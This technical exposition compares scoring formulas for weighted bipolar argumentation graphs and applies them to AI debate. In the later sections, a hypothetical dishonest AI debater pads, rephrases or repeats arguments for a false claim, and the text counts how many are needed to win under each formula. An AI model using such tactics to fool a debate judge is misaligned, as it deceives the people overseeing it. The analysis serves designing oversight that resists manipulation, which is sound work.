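The two sum-based formulas, quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula, always give the same verdict on a root that starts at 0.5 and whose supporters and attackers nobody has answered. The verdict on such a root depends only on whether E is below 0, because every influence step here leaves the base score unchanged when E = 0, raises it when E is positive and lowers it when E is negative. The choice of influence step affects only how far the score ends up from 0.5. In the bridge debate, three assurances, which add up to 0.9, are enough to win under both formulas, while five are needed under DF-QuAD. In deeper graphs the two formulas can disagree, because they compute different strengths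 for the arguments nearest the root.

The Euler-based formula also treats attack and support unevenly, so it lacks the symmetry that Potyka calls duality. Under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, an attacker lowers a claim that starts at 0.5 by exactly as much as an equally strong supporter raises it. Under the Euler-based formula, an attacker of strength 0.8 lowers the same claim to 0.39, while a supporter of strength 0.8 raises it to 0.65. Rewording a claim as its negation and swapping its supporters and attackers can therefore change how far its score moves.

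### The twelve principles

*Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, the conference version of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's work, states twelve principles for scoring formulas. Att(a) and Supp(a) are the sets of arguments that attack and support argument a, respectively.

- **Anonymity.** Renaming the arguments changes no strengths.
- **Independence.** Adding arguments that have no connection to a, whichever way the arrows point, does not change σ(a).
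- **Directionality.** σ(a) depends only on a itself and on arguments from which a path of arrows leads to a.
- **Equivalence.** If w(a) = w(b), and the attackers and supporters of a match those of b one to one in strength, then σ(a) = σ(b).
- **Stability.** If Att(a) and Supp(a) are both empty, then σ(a) = w(a).
- **Neutrality.** Adding an attacker or supporter of strength 0 does not change σ(a).
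- **Monotony.** If w(a) = w(b), Att(a) ⊆ Att(b) and Supp(b) ⊆ Supp(a), then σ(a) ≥ σ(b). The strict version requires σ(a) > σ(b) if b has an extra attacker of strength above 0 and σ(a) > 0, or if a has an extra supporter of strength above 0 and σ(b) < 1.
- **Reinforcement.** Suppose a and b have the same base score, attackers and supporters, except that a has attacker x and supporter x′ where b has attacker y and supporter y′. If σ(x) ≤ σ(y) and σ(x′) ≥ σ(y′), then σ(a) ≥ σ(b). The strict version requires σ(a) > σ(b) if x is weaker than y and σ(a) > 0, or if x′ is stronger than y′ and σ(b) < 1.
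- **Resilience.** If 0 < w(a) < 1, then 0 < σ(a) < 1.
- **Franklin.** Adding an attacker and a supporter of equal strength does not raise σ(a). The strict version says that it leaves σ(a) unchanged.
- **Weakening.** Suppose w(a) > 0 and it is possible to pair every supporter of a with a different attacker at least as strong. If some attack is then left over, either an unpaired attacker of strength above 0 or an attacker stronger than its partner, then σ(a) < w(a).
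- **Strengthening.** The same holds with attackers and supporters swapped: if w(a) < 1 and some support is left over, then σ(a) > w(a).

Some of these axioms restrict the information a formula can use. Under equivalence, an objection of strength 0.6 counts the same whether it faced ten rebuttals or none. Under anonymity, a formula cannot use what an argument says or how its premises fit together. Mossakowski and Neuhaus therefore treat anonymity as a choice about what to study, and say that a formula that used an argument's internal structure might give interesting results. As long as anonymity holds, whoever builds the graph has to merge restatements.

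Under monotony, more support never hurts an argument and more attack never helps it. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that this follows from independence, directionality, stability, neutrality and reinforcement. The proof adds a new supporter in two stages. By neutrality, a supporter of strength 0 changes nothing, and by reinforcement, raising its strength cannot lower the target's. A debater who pads a case with extra supporters relies on the strict version of monotony. Mossakowski and Neuhaus list a similar condition, which they call counting, as optional.

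Amgoud and Ben-Naim regard resilience as optional too. In one of their examples, learning that Tweety is a penguin should bring the argument "Tweety is a bird, therefore it flies" down to 0. But if Paula wants to go to a restaurant because it has the best Mexican food, and Paul says the food is much better elsewhere, these are two opinions and neither should bring the other down to 0. A formula whose only inputs are numbers and arrows can't distinguish the two cases, so they chose the cautious rule for both.

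They defend the Franklin axiom on the grounds that an argument is a chain of premises, inference and conclusion. An attack on one part can break the whole chain, whereas support for one part doesn't strengthen the others. They therefore allow an attack to count for more than support of the same strength, but not for less. They think the strict version, under which the two cancel, suits decisions in which each argument represents a criterion that an option meets or fails.

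Weakening and strengthening leave many cases undecided. With one assurance in the bridge debate, the 0.3 assurance pairs with the stronger 0.8 objection, so weakening requires the root to end below 0.5. With two or more assurances, weakening no longer applies, because there is no second attacker to pair with the second assurance. Strengthening doesn't apply either, because no assurance is as strong as the objection. Neither principle then determines whether the root should end above or below 0.5, so the formulas can differ.

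### Which formula satisfies which principle

The table covers graphs without loops. "Yes" means that the formula satisfies the principle for all base scores from 0 to 1, and "inside only" means that it does so if every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1. The entries follow from the formulas, and a few differ from the published entries.

| Principle | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
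|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity, independence, directionality, equivalence | yes | yes | yes |
| Stability, neutrality | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotony and reinforcement | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict monotony and strict reinforcement | inside only | inside only | inside only |
| Resilience | inside only | yes | yes |
| Franklin and strict Franklin | no | yes | yes |
| Weakening | inside only | yes | inside only |
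| Strengthening | inside only | yes | inside only |

Most of DF-QuAD's failures come from arguments with a strength of exactly 1. One such attacker makes the product of the (1 − a) terms 0, so further attackers have no effect. Suppose a claim at 0.5 has a supporter and an attacker, both of strength 1. The two cancel, and the claim stays at 0.5. If the opponent adds an attacker of strength 0.9, E is still 0 and the claim stays at 0.5, which violates both weakening and strict monotony. If the claim has only the attacker of strength 1, it falls to 0, which violates resilience.

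No argument can reach a strength of 1 under DF-QuAD unless some base score is 1, so keeping all base scores below 1 removes these failures. (The table in the journal version of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's work marks resilience and strict reinforcement as violated even then, but the formula satisfies both.) But the improvement can be very small. If we replace both strengths of 1 with 0.99, the extra attacker of strength 0.9 lowers the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.4955. The strict principles require a change in the right direction but set no minimum size.

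Amgoud and Ben-Naim list Franklin among the principles that DF-QuAD satisfies, in both versions, but the formula violates it at ordinary scores. Adding an attacker and a supporter of strength x multiplies both products by (1 − x), so E shrinks to (1 − x) × E. In the bridge debate, the objection alone puts the root at 0.10. If each side then adds an argument of strength 0.5, E goes from −0.8 to −0.4 and the root rises to 0.30. Franklin forbids any rise, so under DF-QuAD the side that is behind can gain when both sides add equally strong arguments. DF-QuAD does satisfy a weaker condition, that a claim keeps its base score if its attackers and supporters match one to one in strength.

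Amgoud and Ben-Naim designed the Euler-based formula to satisfy all twelve principles, and they prove that it does for loop-free graphs with no base score of 1. The exception is an argument with a base score of 0. Its score stays at 0 under this formula, which violates strengthening. Under quadratic energy, the score of such an argument rises only once its support exceeds its attack. Until then, adding a supporter leaves the score at 0, which violates strict monotony.

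If every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1, quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula both satisfy all twelve principles. But when a claim with a base score of 0.5 faces an unanswered objection scored at 0.8, quadratic energy lowers the claim to 0.30 and the Euler-based formula lowers it to 0.39. Many other curves that rise steadily with the difference between the two sums would also satisfy the principles, so the principles can rule out bad formulas but are far from identifying a single good one.

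### Two test cases

Amgoud and Ben-Naim give two examples of what can go wrong. One concerns QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. QuAD computes one score from the attackers alone and another from the supporters alone:

f₁ = w × (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₘ)

f₂ = 1 − (1 − w) × (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₙ)

If an argument has both attackers and supporters, its strength is the average of f₁ and f₂. If it has only one kind, its strength is the corresponding score.

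In Amgoud and Ben-Naim's example, an argument has one supporter of strength 0.8 and two attackers of strength 0.8 and 0.9. The attackers clearly outweigh the supporter, so the argument should lose strength. But if its base score is 0.2, then f₁ is 0.004 and f₂ is 0.84, and QuAD raises the score to 0.422. If the base score is 0.7, QuAD lowers it to 0.477. Whether the supporter outweighs the attackers under QuAD therefore depends on the argument's base score. They put the switch at a base score of 0.5, but for these numbers it comes at about 0.45, where QuAD leaves the score unchanged.

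DF-QuAD gives 0.164 and 0.574 in the two cases, both below the base score. It also removes the discontinuity that its name refers to. Under QuAD, a claim with a base score of 0.5 and an attacker of strength 0.8 falls to 0.10. Adding a supporter of strength 0.001 makes QuAD start averaging, and the claim's score jumps to 0.30. Under DF-QuAD, the same supporter raises the score by 0.0005.

The other example affects both formulas. An argument with a base score of 0.10 has one supporter of strength 0.99 and no attackers. QuAD and DF-QuAD both give it 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.991, slightly more than its supporter's strength. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call this the big jump problem. They illustrate it with the argument that restaurant Y serves good food because restaurant X does and both are Italian. Someone supports this argument by pointing out that the restaurants use the same products. Even if that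 is certain, the analogy may still be weak, because the restaurants may have different chefs. The formulas also raise an argument that starts at 0.5 to 0.995, so one strong supporter nearly erases the difference between a poor argument and a decent one.

The Euler-based formula gives the same argument 0.22. Quadratic energy, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim do not test, gives about 0.55.

In the longer version of their work, they add a thirteenth principle, inertia, to rule out such jumps. Under inertia, a new supporter may close at most half the distance between an argument's current strength and 1. The longer version also replaces eᴱ with 2ᴱ, and the formula needs this change to satisfy inertia. A supporter adds at most 1 to E, so it at most doubles 2ᴱ, which always closes less than half the remaining distance. With eᴱ, a new supporter can close more than half if the argument already has a lot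 of support. Quadratic energy fails inertia in the same way. A first supporter of strength 1 closes half the distance, but a second one closes 60% of what remains.

Whether the jump to 0.991 is a mistake depends on what the support arrow means, and the graph uses the same arrow for two kinds of support. If the supporter only makes a bad analogy a little better, 0.991 is far too high. If the supporter is a proof that the judge has checked line by line, and it supports a root claim that starts at 0.10 because its defender bears the burden of proof, the root should end near 1 and 0.22 is far too low. DF-QuAD in effect treats each supporter as a separate and sufficient reason, while the Euler-based formula treats it as a modest improvement to an existing argument.

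### From 29 properties to two

Other researchers besides Amgoud and Ben-Naim wrote such lists. Baroni, Rago and Toni collected 29 properties that had been published for various kinds of graph. Many of these properties expressed the same idea in different settings. For example, one property for graphs with only attacks requires an argument without attackers to keep its base score, and another for graphs with only support requires the same of an argument without supporters.

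They sorted the 29 into 11 groups. Five groups compare an argument's strength with its own base score:

- An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score.
- Attackers without supporters lower it.
- Supporters without attackers raise it.
- An argument that has lost strength must have an attacker.
- An argument that has gained strength must have a supporter.

The other six axioms compare two arguments. One requires arguments in the same position to have the same strength. The remaining five set the direction in which an argument's strength changes if it has more attackers, more supporters, a higher base score, weaker attackers or stronger supporters.

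Each group has several versions, depending on whether comparisons are strict and on whether arguments of strength 0 count. The second choice matters because under one published formula for graphs with only attacks, the weighted card-based semantics, an argument's strength depends partly on how many attackers it has, regardless of their strength. An argument with a base score of 0.8 falls to 0.4 if it has one attacker of strength 0, and to 0.07 if it has ten. When Baroni and colleagues tabulated the possible versions, most cells were empty because nobody had proposed those properties yet.

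They then derived all 11 groups from two principles, both of which depend on a way of comparing sets of arguments. Set B is at least as strong as set C if one can pair every member of C with a different member of B that is at least as strong. B is stronger than C if, in addition, C is not at least as strong as B.

**Balance** compares an argument's attackers with its supporters. If the two sets are equally strong, σ(a) = w(a). If the attackers are stronger, σ(a) is lower than w(a), and if the supporters are stronger, it is higher. The non-strict version of this comparison also allows σ(a) to equal w(a) when one set is stronger. Strict balance adds the converse, so σ(a) may be below w(a) only if the attackers are stronger, and above it only if the supporters are.

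**Monotonicity** requires σ(b) ≥ σ(a) when argument b has at least as high a base score as argument a, at least as strong a set of supporters, and no stronger a set of attackers. Strict monotonicity requires σ(b) > σ(a) when b is also strictly better in at least one of these respects, with exceptions for scores that have already reached 0 or 1.

Strict balance implies the five groups of properties about an argument's own base score, and strict monotonicity implies the other six. Anyone who proposes a new formula therefore has to prove two properties instead of 29. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) report in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* that the components of DF-QuAD and quadratic energy satisfy balance and monotonicity.

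In the bridge debate with two assurances, neither the assurances nor the objection form the stronger set under strict balance, because two arguments cannot pair with one and neither assurance reaches 0.8. Strict balance therefore requires the root to stay at exactly 0.5, and the bridge would pass under the usual cut-off. DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula all violate strict balance here, with scores of about 0.36, 0.48 and 0.47. The property is harmless in graphs with only attacks or only support, where several formulas satisfy it, but it would be a bad requirement for a debate.

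### Different rules for attackers and supporters

DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula all combine attackers the same way they combine supporters, then subtract one result from the other. Munro, Bloch and Lesot (2026) argue in *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* that this is too restrictive. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt but the defence does not have to prove innocence, so evidence for the two sides should not go through the same calculation.

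Aggregative semantics computes an argument's strength in three steps instead of two. One function combines the attackers into a number, another does the same for the supporters, and a third calculates the strength from those two numbers and the base score. The choices for each function include the average, the product, the minimum, the maximum and DF-QuAD's rule.

This makes it possible to drop the idea that more arguments are always better. Munro and colleagues point out that a stupid argument may make its own side less credible. If supporters' strengths are averaged, adding a weak supporter to strong ones lowers their combined weight. In the bridge debate, a hundred assurances at 0.3 would average 0.3, so with the rest of DF-QuAD unchanged, the padding would leave the root at 0.25. However, averaging would also penalize honest debaters. An unopposed claim at 0.5 with one supporter of strength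 0.9 scores 0.95. If its defender adds a second, independent piece of evidence worth 0.3, the average drops to 0.6 and the claim to 0.80, which violates monotony.

Every aggregative semantics still satisfies anonymity, independence, directionality and equivalence. Stability, neutrality, monotony and reinforcement hold if the three functions meet fairly simple conditions. Franklin, weakening and strengthening no longer follow from conditions on each function separately, so a designer has to check all three functions together. For example, a formula that averages each side before applying DF-QuAD's influence step violates weakening. Suppose a claim at 0.5 has one supporter of strength 0.7 and two attackers of strengths 0.8 and 0.3. The attackers average only 0.55, so the claim rises to 0.575. Weakening requires it to fall, because the stronger attacker outweighs the supporter and nothing offsets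 the weaker attacker.

Munro and colleagues tested 512 combinations of functions on one example graph, choosing from eight functions for each of the three steps. DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula gave the graph's main claim a score of 0.49 or 0.50. The new combinations gave it scores across the whole range from 0 to 1, including 0 with one set of functions and 0.99 with another. Of the 12 new combinations they describe in detail, all but one obviously violate weakening, strengthening or both.

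They present this variety as an advantage because a designer can fit the formula to the setting. It is also a risk in an AI debate, because whoever chooses the functions can produce almost any verdict from the same graph. The designer would have to choose the functions before the debate begins and give reasons that do not depend on which side is expected to be honest.

Some formulas are also discontinuous. To model a judge who presumes innocence until the evidence reaches a threshold, Munro and colleagues use a formula that changes abruptly when the attackers' average score is 0.5. In their example, raising one attacker's score from 0.59 to 0.60 lowers the claim's score from 0.6 to 0.03. A threshold may be right for a court, where people have long argued about where it should lie, but a difference of 0.01 is noise when a language model supplies the scores.

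### Why loops cause trouble

Potyka proves that in a graph without loops, one pass inwards from the unanswered arguments is enough to compute the scores for any formula with the usual kind of aggregation and influence steps. Mossakowski and Neuhaus combine five aggregation functions with five influence functions and show that all 25 resulting formulas produce definite scores on every loop-free graph.

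Loops arise easily in a debate, for example when each side says that the other's expert is unreliable. Each argument's strength then depends on the other's, so neither can be calculated first. The usual solution is to start every argument at its base score, recalculate all the strengths at once, and repeat until they stop changing. Convergence means that the strengths eventually settle.

Sometimes the strengths never settle. Suppose two arguments attack each other and both have a base score of 1. Under DF-QuAD, the first round of calculation takes both strengths to 0. Because neither attacker then has any strength, both return to 1 in the next round, and they keep alternating forever. If both base scores are 0.8, the strengths settle at about 0.44.

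Lower base scores do not always help. In an example from Potyka, two arguments have base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's strength goes from 0.9 to 0.18, 0.96, 0.06 and 0.99, and the swings keep getting wider. Under quadratic energy, the strengths also end up alternating between two states. The verdict on such a claim would depend on the round in which the program stopped.

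Changing the aggregation function or the influence function only partly solves the problem. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that, under their conditions, no formula that adds up strengths can converge on every graph, and that the Euler-based formula fails to converge on some. They also give three new formulas that always converge. Potyka shows that the known convergence guarantees come from limiting how far a score can move, which also limits how far good evidence can move it.

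Another option is to keep the formula but move each strength only part of the way towards its newly calculated value before recalculating. In Potyka's example, DF-QuAD still oscillates when each step covers 80% of the distance, but settles at about 0.64 and 0.36 when each step covers 50%. As the steps get smaller, the calculation approaches a continuous process, in which each strength changes smoothly over time. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018) presents quadratic energy in this form. Potyka reported in 2018 that nobody had found a graph on which the continuous version fails to converge, but nobody had proved that it always converges.

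Scoring formulas often fail to converge on some test sets. Rapberger and colleagues tested two methods on artificially generated argumentation problems. Standard formulas applied to a graph of complete arguments converged in about 70% of cases, and their own method, which scores the underlying assumptions directly, converged in 90%. In *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, Wang and Shen propose a different definition of strength, called bilateral gradual semantics, as a solution for graphs with loops in general.

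AI debate can prevent loops more simply by using the ordering rule from the parliamentary graphs, under which arguments can attack or support only earlier ones. In the quarrel over the two experts, only the later accusation would then count against the earlier one. The first speaker would have to repeat the accusation to respond, so the rule favors whoever speaks last.

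## Which axioms a dishonest debater can exploit

A dishonest debater can choose its arguments to suit the scoring formula. If an axiom guarantees that a certain kind of argument helps, the debater can produce more of that kind.

The counts below are calculations from applying the formulas to the bridge debate, not experimental results. As before, the root claim is false and starts at 0.5, the wind-load objection has a strength of 0.8, and each of the dishonest debater's assurances is worth 0.3.

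### What each axiom lets through

Under **Neutrality**, an argument of strength 0 has no effect, so a debater gains nothing from claims the judge has rejected outright. But the axiom doesn't protect against large numbers of very weak arguments, which a language model can write quickly. At a strength of 0.01 each, 80 such arguments cancel the wind-load objection under quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula, and 161 outweigh it under DF-QuAD.

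Under **Independence**, arguments unconnected to a claim cannot change its score. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2025) examines the counting semantics, a formula that violates this axiom. It divides the effect of every attack by one number for the whole graph, such as the largest number of attackers that any argument has. In one of the paper's examples, an argument with a single unanswered attacker has a score of 0.02, and adding a second attacker raises it to 0.26 because the divisor goes from 1 to 2. By the same arithmetic, a debater whose claim scored 0.02 could raise it to 0.90 by adding eleven unconnected arguments, ten of which attack the eleventh.

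The three formulas used here satisfy independence, so that trick fails against them. But the axiom does not test relevance. If the person or system building the graph draws an arrow from "the contractor has won awards" to the root claim, the remark counts even if it is irrelevant.

**Stability** gives an unanswered assertion its full base score. This helps an honest expert who can't explain a judgement, but it also helps a dishonest debater whose opponent ran out of time to reply. In a debate with a length limit, debaters often leave an assertion unanswered only because they have more important points to make.

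A formula that satisfies **Equivalence** uses only scores, so it cannot favour one debater when both have the same numbers, but it also counts a paraphrase as a new argument. Suppose the dishonest debater has one argument, scored at 0.6, that a similar design passed inspection. Against the objection at 0.8, this leaves the root at 0.40 under DF-QuAD, so the verdict is "false". If the debater then rephrases the argument and the graph-builder misses the repetition, the root rises to 0.52 under DF-QuAD and to 0.57 under the other two formulas, which reverses the verdict.

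**Strict monotony**, which makes every extra supporter count, prevents a formula from ignoring corroboration. It is also what makes padding work.

**Weakening** gives the honest debater a defence, because it requires the root to fall below its base score when the attackers match the supporters one to one with some attack left over. An honest debater who faces ten assurances can therefore guarantee a "false" verdict by adding nine more objections worth at least 0.3 each. This is difficult because the objections have to be true, while the dishonest debater's assurances only have to sound true.

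### Padding

The table shows the root's strength as the assurances accumulate and nobody answers them.

| Assurances | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.505 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.60 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

As before, three assurances are enough under the sum-based formulas and five under DF-QuAD. The last row also matters if anyone reads the score as confidence. With a hundred assurances, the sum-based formulas give a score that makes the bridge's safety look nearly certain, even though nobody has answered the objection. The DF-QuAD score never goes above 0.60, because the objection limits how far support can outweigh attack.

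DF-QuAD does better because it gives strong arguments disproportionately more weight than weak ones. For a root that starts at 0.5, it returns "true" when the product of the (1 − s) terms for the supporters is no larger than the product for the attackers. Taking logarithms turns this into a comparison of two sums, where an argument of strength s has weight −ln(1 − s). An assurance at 0.3 has weight 0.36 and the objection at 0.8 has weight 1.61, so the objection counts as much as about 4.5 assurances. Under the other two formulas, it counts as much as only 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 assurances.

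The gap widens as the objection gets stronger. Outweighing an objection of strength 0.99 takes 13 assurances of strength 0.3 under DF-QuAD, but only four under the two sum-based formulas. If the objection has strength 1, no number of these assurances is enough under DF-QuAD, while four are still enough under the other two. This suggests giving a strength of 1 to any objection that the judge has fully checked, though a mistaken check would then be almost impossible to correct with other evidence.

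### Refuted arguments that still count

So far the honest debater has ignored the assurances. Suppose instead that it refutes every one of them, each time with an argument of strength 0.99 that nobody answers. What remains of an assurance depends heavily on the formula:

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of a refuted assurance | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Refuted assurances needed for "true" | 536 | 6 | 5 |

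Under the Euler-based formula, the dishonest debater can win with five claims even if the opponent refutes all of them. Further refutation doesn't solve the problem, because the formula never lowers a claim's score below the square of its base score, here 0.09. Nine such claims therefore always outweigh the objection.

The problem is worse for arguments with high base scores. If the dishonest debater persuades the scorer to give a base score of 0.9 to the false statement that wind load appears in an appendix, that argument keeps a score of at least 0.81 however thoroughly the opponent refutes it, which is enough by itself to beat the 0.8 objection. Under DF-QuAD, one refutation of strength 0.99 reduces the same statement's score to 0.009.

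Resilience requires only that a refuted argument keep a score above 0. DF-QuAD satisfies it here with a score of 0.003. The damage comes from the other formulas, which leave refuted arguments with higher scores.

Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues defend resilience in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (2017) by citing debates about capital punishment and abortion, where no formal rule lets one argument completely defeat another. By contrast, a refutation can be final in a debate about whether a load table includes wind.

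But resilience can also help an honest debater. Suppose the judge wrongly believes a rebuttal of the wind-load objection and gives it 0.99. Under DF-QuAD the objection falls from 0.8 to 0.008, and the dishonest debater needs only one assurance to win. Under quadratic energy the objection falls to 0.40 and the dishonest debater needs two assurances, while under the Euler-based formula it falls to 0.72 and the debater needs three. If a formula allows rebuttals to nearly eliminate an argument, it does so whether or not the rebuttals are sound, so the choice of formula depends on whether the judge is better at assessing rebuttals or original claims. Debate is used in the hope that judges are good at assessing rebuttals, which favours DF-QuAD.

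### Quality against quantity

A formula that counts only the strongest argument on each side stops padding completely. With the rest of DF-QuAD unchanged, the root's score in the bridge debate stays at 0.25.

But when only the strongest argument on each side counts, three independent honest objections scored at 0.5 each lose to one false supporting argument scored at 0.6, which raises the root to 0.55. A hundred such objections would lose too. Under DF-QuAD, the three objections have a combined strength of 0.875, and the root falls to 0.36. Counting only the strongest argument also raises the reward for deceiving the scorer, since a single false claim scored at 0.81 would outweigh the wind-load objection and every other argument on the objection's side.

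Amgoud and colleagues state three axioms for this conflict, in graphs that contain only attacks. Each axiom compares two arguments, a and b, with the same base score.

- **Quality precedence.** If b has an attacker stronger than every attacker of a, then a ends up stronger than b, provided that a's strength is above 0.
- **Cardinality precedence.** If a has more attackers of strength above 0 than b has, then a ends up weaker than b, provided that b's strength is above 0.
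- **Compensation.** In at least one graph, a has more attackers, b has the strongest attacker, and the two end up equally strong.

No formula can satisfy more than one of quality precedence, cardinality precedence and compensation. When argument a has several weak attackers and argument b has one strong attacker, quality precedence requires a to be stronger than b, cardinality precedence requires a to be weaker, and compensation requires them to be equally strong in at least one such case.

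Amgoud and colleagues illustrate them by comparing an argument that has two attackers, each of which is also attacked, with an argument that has one unattacked attacker. All base scores are 1.

| Formula for a target with base score w | Two weakened attackers | One unanswered attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Max-based: w / (1 + strongest attacker) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Card-based: w / (1 + number of attackers + their average strength) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
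| h-categorizer: w / (1 + sum of attackers) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

They recommend cardinality precedence for questions like who is the best YouTuber, where the number of followers matters more than who the followers are. A dishonest debater can exploit this axiom, because under it two weak arguments do more damage than one excellent argument. Quality precedence is for debates that need expertise. If a Fields medallist and three students disagree about a mathematical claim, we would probably believe the medallist. But there we know who has the medal, whereas the judge of an AI debate has to recognise the better argument from its content, on a subject the debaters know more about.

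Amgoud and colleagues prove that no formula can rank targets by their strongest attacker (quality precedence) and give some smaller credit for the others while also satisfying independence, directionality, equivalence, stability, resilience and strict reinforcement. Among targets whose strongest attacker has a given strength z between 0 and 1, strict reinforcement makes the score depend on the second attacker, so each z needs a whole range of scores. Quality precedence forbids the ranges for different values of z from overlapping. There cannot be that many separate ranges, because each would contain a fraction that no other range contains, and there are more values of z than fractions.

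A judge who needs only a verdict, not a number, can get around this proof by comparing the best argument on each side and using the second-best only to break a tie. Under this rule, one supporting argument at 0.6 would still defeat three objections at 0.5.

All three formulas for the bridge debate satisfy the remaining axiom, compensation, which doesn't specify how many weak arguments should equal a strong one. *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation* (Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, 2023) makes that number adjustable by raising each attacker's strength to a power α before adding. It then takes (d/c)^α attackers of strength c to do as much damage as one of strength d. As α approaches 0, only the number of attackers matters, and as α grows without limit, only the strongest attacker does.

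The formula covers only attacks, but a designer could use the same sums to compare supporters with attackers. The next table shows how many weaker arguments would then equal or outweigh a stronger one.

| α | 0.3 against one 0.8 | 0.5 against one 0.6 | 0.4 against one 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 135 | 3 | 32 |

An α of about 3 looks like a decent setting for the bridge debate. The dishonest debater would need 19 assurances instead of three, and the three honest objections at 0.5 would still beat a supporter at 0.6. But as the last column shows, an honest debater with evidence at 0.4 would need eight pieces instead of two to match one false claim scored at 0.8. This happens because the formula treats padding and real cumulative evidence the same way. Doder and colleagues prove that for any larger group of weak attackers and smaller group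 of strong ones, with equal strength within each group, exactly one value of α makes the two groups balance. Whoever designs the debate can therefore decide how many weak arguments should equal a strong one and calculate α from that.

### Open-mindedness and conservativeness

Another way to limit padding is to restrict how far weak arguments can move a score. Potyka and Booth (2024), in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, treat this as a balance between the two demands in the title. A formula is **open-minded** if, whatever an argument's starting strength, adding more and more unanswered supporters of strength 1 moves its strength towards 1, and adding such attackers moves it towards 0. An honest debater needs something like this when the judge starts out badly wrong.

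Quadratic energy is open-minded, but the Euler-based formula is not, because it never lets a claim's strength fall below the square of its base score, however strong the evidence against it. A false root claim that starts at 0.8 can never fall below 0.64, so the honest debater cannot win. DF-QuAD passed an earlier version of the open-mindedness test, by Potyka, which covered mainly the influence step. It fails the newer version because a claim's existing attackers limit how much new support can raise it. If a claim has one attacker at 0.5, its support can never exceed its attack by more than 0.5.

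Potyka and Booth point out that the open-minded formulas then available all add up argument strengths, so enough arguments of strength 0.01 can overturn anything. In their example, many film reviewers calling the acting "okay" should not add up to a verdict that the acting was great.

They propose two limits, both of which depend on an argument's strongest supporter, S*, and strongest attacker, A*. **Absolute conservativeness** requires the strength σ of an argument with base score w to satisfy

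min(w, 1 − A*) ≤ σ ≤ max(w, S*)

**Relative conservativeness** lets the strength move part of the way from the base score to 0 or 1:

w − f(A*) × w ≤ σ ≤ w + f(S*) × (1 − w)

Here f is a strictly increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, such as f(x) = x.

These limits don't prevent padding when the root starts at the cut-off of 0.5. With f(x) = x, assurances at 0.3 can raise the root from 0.5 to 0.65, which is enough to win. The limits begin to matter when the root starts lower. From a base score of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44, so a debater with no argument stronger than 0.3 can't win, even if the opponent says nothing.

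DF-QuAD is not relatively conservative, although Potyka and Booth list it as such. With no opposition, enough supporters at 0.3 raise any claim arbitrarily close to 1, which the definition rules out for every possible f. For example, two such supporters raise a root from 0.2 to 0.61.

They also propose two new formulas. TAC, which satisfies absolute conservativeness, subtracts the strongest attacker from the strongest supporter to get E, and then sets the strength to max(w, E) if E is positive or 0, and to min(w, 1 + E) if E is negative. CRC, which is both open-minded and relatively conservative, uses DF-QuAD's influence step with a new aggregation:

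E = λ × S* − (1 − λ) × A*

The weight λ is the supporters' share of the total strength on both sides. The number of arguments on each side therefore affects how close E comes to S* or −A*, but can't take it beyond either. The table applies both formulas to the cases above, along with the three usual formulas and the rule that counts only the strongest argument on each side.

| Formula | Unanswered assurances needed | Refuted assurances needed | Root with three objections at 0.5 and one supporter at 0.6 |
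|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 5 | 536 | 0.36 |
| Quadratic energy | 3 | 6 | 0.28 |
| Euler-based | 3 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Strongest only | no number is enough | no number is enough | 0.55 |
| TAC | 1 | no number is enough | 0.50 |
| CRC | 8 | about 71,000 | 0.41 |

TAC does surprisingly badly because one assurance at 0.3 makes E equal to −0.5, which returns the root to exactly 0.5, and the tie counts as "true". CRC resists padding better than the three usual formulas and also lets the three honest objections win.

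CRC has weaknesses too. For a root at 0.5, its verdict depends on each side's total strength multiplied by that side's best score, so a debater who also has one decent argument needs much less padding. With one supporter at 0.6, two assurances are enough. CRC also violates strict monotony, because a second supporter weaker than the best one adds nothing when a claim has no attackers. An honest debater with several independent pieces of evidence at 0.3 for a true claim that starts at 0.2 can therefore raise it only to 0.44, the same limit the dishonest debater faces.

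### Merging arguments that say the same thing

Padding often repeats the same points, so a scoring rule could discount repetition. *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that arguments often overlap. *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* (Amgoud and David, 2021) adds a step before aggregation that lowers attackers' strengths according to how similar they are to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

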